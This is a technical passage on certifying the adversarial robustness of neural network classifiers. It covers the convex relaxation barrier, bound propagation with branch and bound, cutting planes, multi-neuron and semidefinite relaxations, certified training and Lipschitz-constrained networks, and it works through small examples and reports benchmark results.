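A layer-wise convex relaxation replaces each activation function with a convex set that contains its graph. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the smallest such set is the triangle that Wong and Kolter used, so a linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron is the tightest relaxation of this kind. Fast-Lin and CROWN quickly compute lower bounds on its optimum.

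Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original problem, with the real ReLUs in place of the triangles, gives exactly the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation, although researchers had hoped it would do better. The dual moves the equations that link a neuron's input to its output into the objective, each multiplied by a free number. The minimisation then splits into one small problem per neuron, which is to find the smallest value of a linear function on the ReLU's graph between l and u. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the smallest convex set around it, which here is the triangle, so using the graph instead does not tighten the bound.

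The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and step functions, and max pooling with non-overlapping windows. It does not cover semidefinite relaxations, methods that relax several neurons jointly, Lipschitz bounds or exact solvers.

The barrier also matters in practice. In experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time, Salman and colleagues found that solving the best layer-wise relaxation exactly closed only a small part of the gap to the attack. One of their MNIST networks was adversarially trained and had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, the fast bound certified 32.5 per cent of the test images and the best relaxation certified 39.9 per cent, while MILP, limited to an hour per image, proved that at least 69.2 per cent were robust. At least 29 per cent of the images were therefore robust but could not be certified by any layer-wise relaxation. With only one hidden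 layer, the limits on the neurons are exact and no error can accumulate, so the whole shortfall comes from relaxing the unstable neurons separately.

The same barrier limits the two-neuron network. At x = (ε, 0), both neurons have input ε and output ε, but their triangles allow each an output of 1.5ε. The smallest margin in the linear program is therefore 1 − 3ε, which certifies a radius of 1/3, the same as Fast-Lin, although r* is 1/2.

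### Optimising the slopes

The improvement that needs the least computation is to choose better lower lines. α-CROWN does this by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent on the certified margin. The bound is valid at every step, so the ascent can stop at any time. Each step repeats the bound calculation, so the running time grows with the number of steps.

For example, let x range from −1 to 1 and let the margin be 0.5 − x + 2·max(0, x), which equals 0.5 + |x|. Replacing max(0, x) with the lower line ax shows that the margin is at least 0.5 + (2a − 1)x. CROWN sets a = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Gradient ascent moves a to 1/2, where the x term cancels and the bound equals the true minimum of 0.5.

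In the two-neuron network, the bound uses both neurons' upper lines, whose slopes cannot be adjusted, so α-CROWN still certifies 1/3. More generally, α-CROWN cannot pass the barrier, however long it runs. According to the α,β-CROWN team's description in Ladner and colleagues, α-CROWN optimises the limits on hidden neurons together with the final bound, but it still relaxes each neuron separately.

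### Branch and bound

A verifier can also split a problem it cannot solve into smaller ones, as mixed-integer solvers do when they fix a neuron as on or off. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes branch and bound as alternating between tightening the bounds and splitting the problem. The verifier closes each case whose certified margin is positive and splits the rest again.

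Most verifiers split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input, because the neuron is linear in each case. The table shows the effect of this split on the two-neuron network.

| Case | Certified margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Neuron 1 off | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 |
| Neuron 1 on | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 |
| Both neurons on | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 |

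Splitting on neuron 1 alone does not raise the certified radius, because the ball is safe only if both cases are. When neuron 1 is on, the worst point moves to (ε, ε). The second neuron's input there is 0, so its true output is 0, but its triangle still allows an output of ε. Every case reaches 1/2, the true distance, only after a second split. The worst case alone therefore understates the value of the first split.

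Splitting the input region also tightens the bound, and works best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of x1 narrows the limits on both neurons and raises the certified radius to 3/8. Halving the range of x2 as well raises it to 2/5. Further halvings bring the radius closer to 1/2 but never reach it, whereas checking the four combinations of signs gives exactly 1/2. But an MNIST image has 784 inputs, so halving each range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

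Fixing a neuron's sign does not automatically improve a bound from bound propagation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that these methods bound each neuron independently and cannot pass on the sign condition. In the earlier example with margin 0.5 + |x|, the verifier could split at x = 0 instead of adjusting the slope. For x ≥ 0 the margin is then 0.5 + x, but the dual-norm formula still minimises it over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and returns −0.5, the same bound as before the split.

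β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier. It subtracts βx from the margin, where β ≥ 0. In the case x ≥ 0 this can only lower the function, so the bound remains valid:

0.5 + x ≥ 0.5 + (1 − β)x.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 everywhere and the bound is exact. The same method works for x ≤ 0 with the opposite sign. In a larger network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier, and β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes. β-CROWN needs no linear programming solver, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

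The number of cases can double with every neuron that the verifier splits on. A good rule for choosing the next neuron keeps the tree smaller but doesn't remove the exponential worst case. For small networks, the α,β-CROWN tool instead passes α-CROWN's limits to a mixed-integer solver, which then has fewer unstable neurons to handle.

### Clipping and other ways to branch

Branch and bound reduces the error from unstable neurons, but the bounds on the remaining neurons may stay loose. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens these bounds during the search by using linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region.

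A simplified version already works on the two-neuron network before any split. At ε = 0.4, Fast-Lin proves that the margin is at least 1 − x1 − 0.8, or 0.2 − x1. An adversarial example can therefore exist only where x1 ≥ 0.2, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining strip, both neurons' inputs range from −0.2 to 0.8 instead of −0.8 to 0.8. The new upper lines give

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8·(2x1 + 0.4) ≤ 0.96,

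so the margin is at least 0.04 and the budget is certified. One round of clipping raises the certified radius from 1/3 to about 0.41. This doesn't contradict the barrier theorem, which concerns a single relaxation with fixed limits, while clipping builds a new relaxation on a smaller region.

The choice of what to split on can also depend on the type of perturbation. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, so the budget is a number of pixels, often called the ℓ0 norm. In a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels. FocusBranch groups these choices by requiring a minimum number of the changed pixels to lie in a given set, and bounds each group with linear relaxations. If a proof fails, it either divides the set or fixes one more pixel as changed. A mixed-integer solver handles the cases it cannot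 divide further.

At a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average. The strongest earlier method verified 42.5 per cent. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 85.9 per cent, in 151 seconds on average, and the strongest earlier method verified 61.4 per cent.

### What branch and bound achieves in 2026

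α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP again in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks in this track ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and time limits varied by benchmark. For a set of residual networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers that classify CIFAR-100 images, it was 100 seconds per image. Vibecheck, a tool that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created with the AI coding agent Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108 tasks. It also combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

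SuperSimple, a much simpler entry, gives an idea of what the search contributes. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the task. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the count for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, the large difference in proofs suggests that methods that take little compute get much closer to the state of the art in attacking networks than in certifying them.

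The organisers' tasks are not a random sample of images. For the CIFAR-100 networks, for example, the benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. In a contribution to the 2026 report, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on the whole test set of 10,000 images for each of six certifiably trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional architecture, and each ε is an ℓ∞ budget.

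| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out, even though certified training makes networks easier to verify. These timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has a robust accuracy between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, and the wide one between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The ordinary network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust.

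### Cutting planes

Instead of splitting a problem, a verifier can add inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation violates. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane. In the two-neuron network, the separate upper lines only give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2ε. In fact,

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε

holds everywhere in the square. The left side is a convex function of the input, so it is enough to check the four corners, and both sides are equal there.

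The cut enters bound propagation through a multiplier, much like a split condition. The expression h1 + h2 − x1 − ε is never positive, so adding it to the margin can only lower the margin:

1 − h1 − h2 ≥ (1 − h1 − h2) + (h1 + h2 − x1 − ε) = 1 − x1 − ε ≥ 1 − 2ε.

This certifies 1/2 without splitting on either neuron. In larger networks, useful cuts are hard to find because there are far too many combinations of neurons to check, and each added cut takes computation.

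GCP-CROWN (2022) extended bound propagation to general cutting planes. Its successor BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from branches it has already verified. For example, if it has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are both on, it can add the condition that at most one of them is on. This condition helps in every other branch where the solver has not fixed both neurons. The α,β-CROWN tool now combines both methods with optimised slopes and branching.

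### Relaxing several neurons together

The cut h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε involves two neurons. A multi-neuron relaxation generates such inequalities systematically by enclosing all possible inputs and outputs of a group of neurons in one convex set. On the two-neuron network, the relaxation adds no false output pairs, because the pairs (h1, h2) that can occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2ε, 0) and (0, 2ε), which is already convex. However, the relaxation has to use the true diamond of inputs to the neurons. If it started from the square obtained by bounding each neuron's input separately, it would be no tighter than two separate triangle relaxations. It would then allow both neurons to output 1.5ε at x = (ε, 0), and the certified radius would fall back to 1/3.

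According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the computation needed to find these sets ranges from about as much as CROWN needs to an amount exponential in the size of the network, depending on how many constraints the user allows.

Multi-neuron relaxations take more computation, but they can provide bounds that no single-neuron relaxation can. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studied which functions can be encoded by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one input, the single-neuron triangle relaxation can bound such a network exactly for every convex piecewise-linear function, and multi-neuron relaxations can do so for every continuous piecewise-linear function.

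With two inputs, separate relaxation fails even for the maximum of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this with a network that computes

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)

for inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle's upper line gives max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, and the resulting bound on the maximum is 1.5. A relaxation that considers the neuron together with x2 finds that max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the correct bound of 1. Rewriting the network cannot rescue the triangle relaxation, because it is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function.

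### Limits of joint relaxation

One might hope that relaxing enough neurons together would always give the exact answer. Mao and colleagues prove that it doesn't, and they have checked their proofs by computer in Lean. Their example has inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons with outputs

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5) and u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The possible pairs (u1, u2) form a triangle near the origin with two spikes along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest output on these pairs is 1. But every convex set that contains both ends also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No relaxation that works through the network one layer at a time can exclude this point, even if it considers all the neurons of a layer together. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant makes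 the error as large as one likes.

Relaxing several layers together helps with this network but not with all networks. Identity layers, which pass their input on unchanged, can be placed between the two halves of the example until no joint relaxation covers both. A relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 per cent at a time fails on some network. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. Like the hardness theorems for r*, it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks have this structure.

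They also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which a layer-wise joint relaxation is exact. This result is only of theoretical interest, because the construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which are the values the verifier is meant to compute.

The more practical suggestion is to use joint relaxations inside branch and bound. In the two-neuron network, the joint relaxation is exact without splitting, while a single-neuron procedure that splits until every neuron is stable ends with four cases. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best layer-wise joint relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer. But this result applies when the single-neuron procedure splits until every neuron is stable. A real verifier can close a case as soon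 as its certified margin is positive, which may happen much earlier. Each joint relaxation also takes longer to compute, so a proof with fewer cases may not be faster.

### Semidefinite programming

Semidefinite relaxations capture dependence between neurons through products of their values. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output h. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that any matrix of actual products satisfies.

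Experiments by Maleki and colleagues showed that a semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter than a linear bound, but also much slower. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite one, for example when a layer has only one neuron. For a layer of n neurons, the matrix in the semidefinite relaxation has about n² entries, and the computing time grows roughly as n³. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, consider semidefinite methods impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

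SDP-CROWN adds a single idea from semidefinite programming to bound propagation. It addresses the ℓ2 norm, for which relaxing each neuron separately gives particularly loose bounds. The neurons' individual limits together form a box around the ℓ2 ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound but computes its constant for the ball itself, which requires one extra parameter per layer.

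The two-neuron network shows the gain. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, we have

h1 + h2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

In the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, each |z| can reach √2·ε. Fast-Lin allows both to reach this maximum at once, so its last term is √2·ε and it certifies a distance of 0.414. But the vector (z1, z2) has length at most √2·ε, so |z1| + |z2| is at most 2ε and the last term is at most ε. The certified margin becomes 1 − 2ε, which gives the exact distance of 1/2. This reduces the last term's coefficient by a factor of √2, the largest improvement that the theory allows for two neurons.

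Chiu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and three fully connected layers, about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The table gives the share of images that each method verified in the ℓ2 norm.

| Method | Verified |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% |
| BICCOS | 6.0% |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

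SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the three bound-propagation methods took up to 289. Branching and cutting planes barely helped, because there were so many unstable neurons that a search could split on only a small fraction of them. The Lipschitz bound took almost no time, and its good result indicates that this network has unusually small Lipschitz constants, so the ranking may differ for ordinary networks. SDP-CROWN's improvement is also specific to ℓ2, because in the ℓ∞ norm the input region is already a box and there is no comparable looseness to correct.

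### Using an attack to shorten an exact search

An attack can make an exact solver faster, although it cannot directly raise a certified bound. To compute r*, a mixed-integer solver needs limits on every neuron, and these depend on its search radius. MIPVerify can start from a radius of 1, the whole range of pixel values, where most neurons are likely to be unstable. If an attack has found an adversarial example at distance r_up, the nearest one cannot be further away, so the solver can search only within that radius. For example, a neuron with input x1 + 0.8 is unstable when x1 ranges from −1 to 1, but it is always on when x1 ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, so the problem no longer needs a switch for it.

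*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) implements this in a tool called Agrify. It runs PGD first, uses the resulting distance to bound the neurons' values, and then minimises the perturbation with a mixed-integer solver. The table gives total times for 98 or 99 MNIST images per network. Venus, another complete verifier, was run on 100 images and only checked whether an adversarial example exists within 15/255.

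| ReLUs | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500, certifiably trained | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

Agrify was between 2.8 and 35 times as fast as MIPVerify. The abstract gives a speedup of up to 69 times over other tools, but the published timings don't contain such a ratio. The attack may not account for all of the speedup, since Agrify also computes the neurons' limits by a different method. Venus was faster on three of the four networks, but it did not search for the nearest adversarial example.

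By default, Agrify searches only for examples of the runner-up class, so the distance it finds can be larger than r*. The attack's upper bound must apply to the distance being searched for. An adversarial example of any class gives an upper bound on r*, but bounding the distance to a chosen class requires an example in which that class overtakes the original one.

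## Networks trained to be certifiable

The width of the interval depends on the network as well as on the verifier and the attack. For example, scaling x2 by a factor t between 0 and 1 in the two-neuron network makes the hidden neurons compute h1 = max(0, x1 + t·x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 − t·x2). The original network has t = 1. For every t, the largest value of h1 + h2 in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is 2ε, so r* is always 1/2. But bounding the two neurons separately gives only h1 + h2 ≤ 2(1 + t)ε, and Fast-Lin gives h1 + h2 ≤ (2 + t)ε, so their certified radii shrink as t grows.

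| t | r* | Radius from separate ranges | Radius from Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At t = 0, even the cruder bound is exact. Certified training is meant to find weights like these. It can also reduce accuracy, because the output of a network with t = 0 does not depend on x2. The original network assigns (0, 1.2) to class B, but the network with t = 0 assigns it to A, which is an error if B is the right label.

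### Training on a bound

Training a classifier usually means minimising the cross-entropy loss by gradient descent. If g_j is the margin of the true class over rival j, this loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−g_j)), so it falls as any margin grows. Robust training would ideally minimise the largest loss in the ball around each training image, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an attacked image, which is a lower bound on the largest loss. Certified training replaces each margin in the formula with a certified lower bound, which gives an upper bound on the largest loss.

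In the original two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, the smallest margin is 0.4, Fast-Lin's bound on it is 0.1, and the bound from separate ranges is −0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.51, 0.64, and 0.80.

Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound, which equals Fast-Lin's. Each step in computing the bound is a matrix multiplication or a simple formula in the limits l and u. Software can therefore differentiate the bound with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can raise it.

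Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes less computation. It keeps a separate range for every neuron, with centre μ and half-width r. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for a layer with weights W and constants b:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer, about twice as many as running the network on one image.

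### Why this narrows the interval

Part of the reason is that fewer neurons are unstable after training. In Fast-Lin's bound, an unstable neuron that uses the upper line lowers the certified margin by |v|·u·|l|/(u − l), where v is its weight in the bound. Gradient descent can shrink this reduction by shrinking v or by moving l or u to zero, which makes the neuron stable. IBP also favours neurons that are always off, because they pass on a range of width zero. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, since certified training left far fewer unstable ReLUs than adversarial training did. IBP-R targets unstable neurons directly by adding a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is based on u·|l| for each unstable neuron, which is twice the area of the neuron's triangle.

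Stability can't be the whole explanation. At t = 0, both neurons in the example are still unstable, but they reach their largest values at the same input, so treating them separately still gives an exact bound. IBP training moves t towards 0 because its bound on the margin, 1 − 2(1 + t)ε, rises as t falls. Adversarial training doesn't move t towards 0, even with a perfect attack, because the true smallest margin is 1 − 2ε for every t.

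This also helps explain why a bound that is nearly useless on ordinary networks can work well in training, where the network changes until the bound fits it. Tightness matters less than whether gradient descent can optimize the bound. IBP has an advantage here because the bounds from tighter relaxations can jump when the weights change slightly (CROWN's lower slopes, for instance, switch between 0 and 1). De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis and colleagues both give this explanation, citing earlier experiments.

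The results De Palma collected from the literature only partly support it. On CIFAR-10, the best IBP-trained networks have a certified accuracy of 56.2 per cent at 2/255 and 35.0 per cent at 8/255. CROWN-IBP, which also uses CROWN's tighter bounds, reaches 54.0 and 32.6 per cent. On TinyImageNet, however, CROWN-IBP reaches 22.1 per cent and IBP 19.8 per cent.

### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

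Training on interval bounds alone is stricter than it needs to be, because branch and bound can later certify many images that IBP cannot. Most recent methods therefore train on something between the attack's loss and the interval loss:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight α on the interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins instead, and then computes the loss.
- SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around the attacked image.
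- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

With α = 1/2 and a perfect attack, CC-IBP's averaged margin in the example above is (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64. MTL-IBP's loss is 0.66. Such a mixture can lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not certify robustness. A verifier computes the certificates after training.

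A smaller α makes training more like adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that lowering α raised clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply. Certified accuracy can never exceed true robust accuracy, so very strict training limits it, just as very lenient training does.

For CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At 2/255, CC-IBP improved on the best pure IBP results, raising clean accuracy from 68.1 to 79.8 per cent and certified accuracy from 56.2 to 63.5 per cent. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 48.9 to 54.1 per cent, but certified accuracy stayed at about 35 per cent.

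### Adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 also use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture (CNN-7) as the student. It classifies more images correctly than a certifiable network, with or without an attack, but is very hard to verify.

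De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. For each neuron in that layer, it computes a range by mixing the student's output on an attacked image with the student's interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then measures the distance from the teacher's output on the clean image to the farther end of this range and adds the square of that distance to the CC-IBP loss. This pushes the whole range toward the teacher's output.

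AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · interval loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the best margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas the usual loss keeps rewarding larger margins without limit.

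The student must be trained to match a robust teacher on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues left out the interval loss and matched the student to a robust teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.5 per cent, compared with the teacher's 42.5 per cent. Matching on attacked images gave 41.6 per cent.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

The table compares CNN-7 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The last column gives attacked accuracy minus certified accuracy in percentage points, which is the share of undecided images.

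| ε | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (CC-Dist's teacher) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | about 72 |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (CC-Dist's teacher) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | about 42 |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |
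| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |

The teachers' certified accuracies come from the first 500 test images, so their undecided shares are approximate. De Palma ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image and used the evaluation images to choose some training settings. This use of evaluation images is common in the field but can slightly inflate the results.

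Training changes the undecided share far more than any of the verifier improvements in the previous section did. However, adversarially trained networks aren't always this hard to certify. At a budget of 1/255 on TinyImageNet, the verifier certified 17.4 per cent of images for the teacher and 32.6 per cent for the CC-Dist student.

The two distillation methods perform similarly, though CC-Dist has better clean accuracy and AD-CERT has better certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and software, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 percentage points higher. But CC-Dist reached only 59.8 per cent in that comparison, well below De Palma's own result, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the difference.

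Training a network to be certifiable lowers its clean accuracy a lot. The CC-Dist student is about 7 points less accurate than its teacher at 2/255 and 23 points less accurate at 8/255. The teacher has already lost some accuracy to adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

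Among the results that De Palma compares, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, at 40.39 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 54.84 per cent. Its architecture limits how fast its scores can change. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, the best accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 73.71 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. The need for a proof explains only part of this 33-point difference, because the leading network on RobustBench is also far larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Among CNN-7 networks, the best accuracy under attack is 42.5 per cent and the best certified accuracy is 35.8 per cent, a difference of less than 7 points.

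It is unclear whether certified training could benefit as much from larger networks and more data. In Kaulen's runs for VNN-COMP 2026, the wide CNN-7 had a lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary one, although timeouts might explain this at 2/255. Certified accuracy has also risen more slowly than accuracy under attack. A certifiable network from 2020 listed on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255, only 3.6 points below AD-CERT's. Over a similar length of time, from 2018 to 2024, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench rose from 44.04 to 73.71 per cent.

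RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at 2/255. The highest certified accuracy mentioned so far at that budget is 66.0 per cent, from Kaulen's ordinary CNN-7. Among the CNN-7 networks of Melis and colleagues, the highest accuracy under attack is 73.6 per cent, from a student network trained without interval bounds. The leading RobustBench network would probably score much higher at 2/255, since it reaches about the same accuracy under attack at 8/255.

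### Certifiable but fragile

The interval can be narrow whether r* is large or small. If we multiply the first-layer weights by 10 in the two-neuron network with t = 0, the margin becomes 1 − 20·max(0, x1). Fast-Lin still certifies the whole distance, which is now only 0.05.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives its exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A network may also resist every perturbation within some radius even if no one can prove it.

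The accuracy table contains both kinds of network. At 8/255, the verifier and the attack leave only 1.35 per cent of images undecided for CC-Dist, but the attack succeeds on 34 per cent of the images that this network classifies correctly. Almost none of the teacher's robustness is proved, yet the attack fails on more of its images.

Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks likewise had narrow intervals after certified training, but one of them had an exact robust error of 83 per cent at ε = 0.4. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to certify, but its accuracy on the ten balanced classes of CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent.

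### Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits

Another way to make a network certifiable is to limit how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. If no layer increases distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius in the ℓp norm as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the certified lower bound is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2. Computing it takes one run of the network, with no search or separate verifier.

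The product of the layers' constants is usually a loose bound, but orthogonal weight matrices make it much tighter because they preserve the Euclidean length of every vector. The first layer of the original two-neuron network, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which helps explain why the product of operator norms gave the exact ℓ2 distance. Some networks are designed with the further goal of making the score equal the distance to the decision boundary. If it does so exactly, the certified radius is r*.

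The main difficulty is to keep the layers orthogonal without making training too slow or the network too weak. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. The method scales to networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 1. For ℓ∞, SortNet builds its layers from ℓ∞ distances. It does well on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but at 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.9 per cent, about 8 points below AD-CERT's.

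*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian and Wegman, 2018) gives a rough idea of how wide the interval can be for such networks. Each class score in its networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is half the difference between the two highest scores. On MNIST, that difference averaged 2.8, which gives an average radius of 1.4. Carlini and Wagner's attack, limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3, reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 20.1 per cent, so for most images r_up is at most 3, or about twice the average certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.17, and an attack limited to 1.5 reduced accuracy from 79.2 to 10.1 per cent. That limit is almost nine times the average radius, but many of the adversarial examples may have been much closer. Both comparisons set an attack limit against an average radius, so neither gives the interval for individual images.

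### Choosing between proof and measured robustness

The main argument for a certifiable network is that its certificates also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse network at 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the network lowered its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. For a network with a differential-equation block, a transferred attack lowered accuracy from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent.

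An attack run for too few iterations can also make a network look more robust than it is. Qian and Wegman attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network within an ℓ2 radius of 3. Its accuracy was 91.7 per cent after 100 iterations, 51.5 per cent after 1,000 and 7.6 per cent after a million. Their own network's accuracy levelled off at 20.1 per cent. The comparison favoured their network, because the other had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Their certificates also did not cover most of the 20.1 per cent, since certifying a radius of 3 requires a score gap of 6, more than twice the average gap.

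The first argument for adversarial training is higher accuracy on unperturbed images. At 8/255, the CC-Dist student misclassifies 45 per cent of them, and its adversarially trained teacher misclassifies 22 per cent. The teacher is also more accurate under the strongest attack tried on both. A new attack would have to succeed on about one in six of the images the teacher still classified correctly under AutoAttack to bring its robust accuracy below the student's certified 35 per cent. At 2/255, the corresponding fraction is about one in eight.

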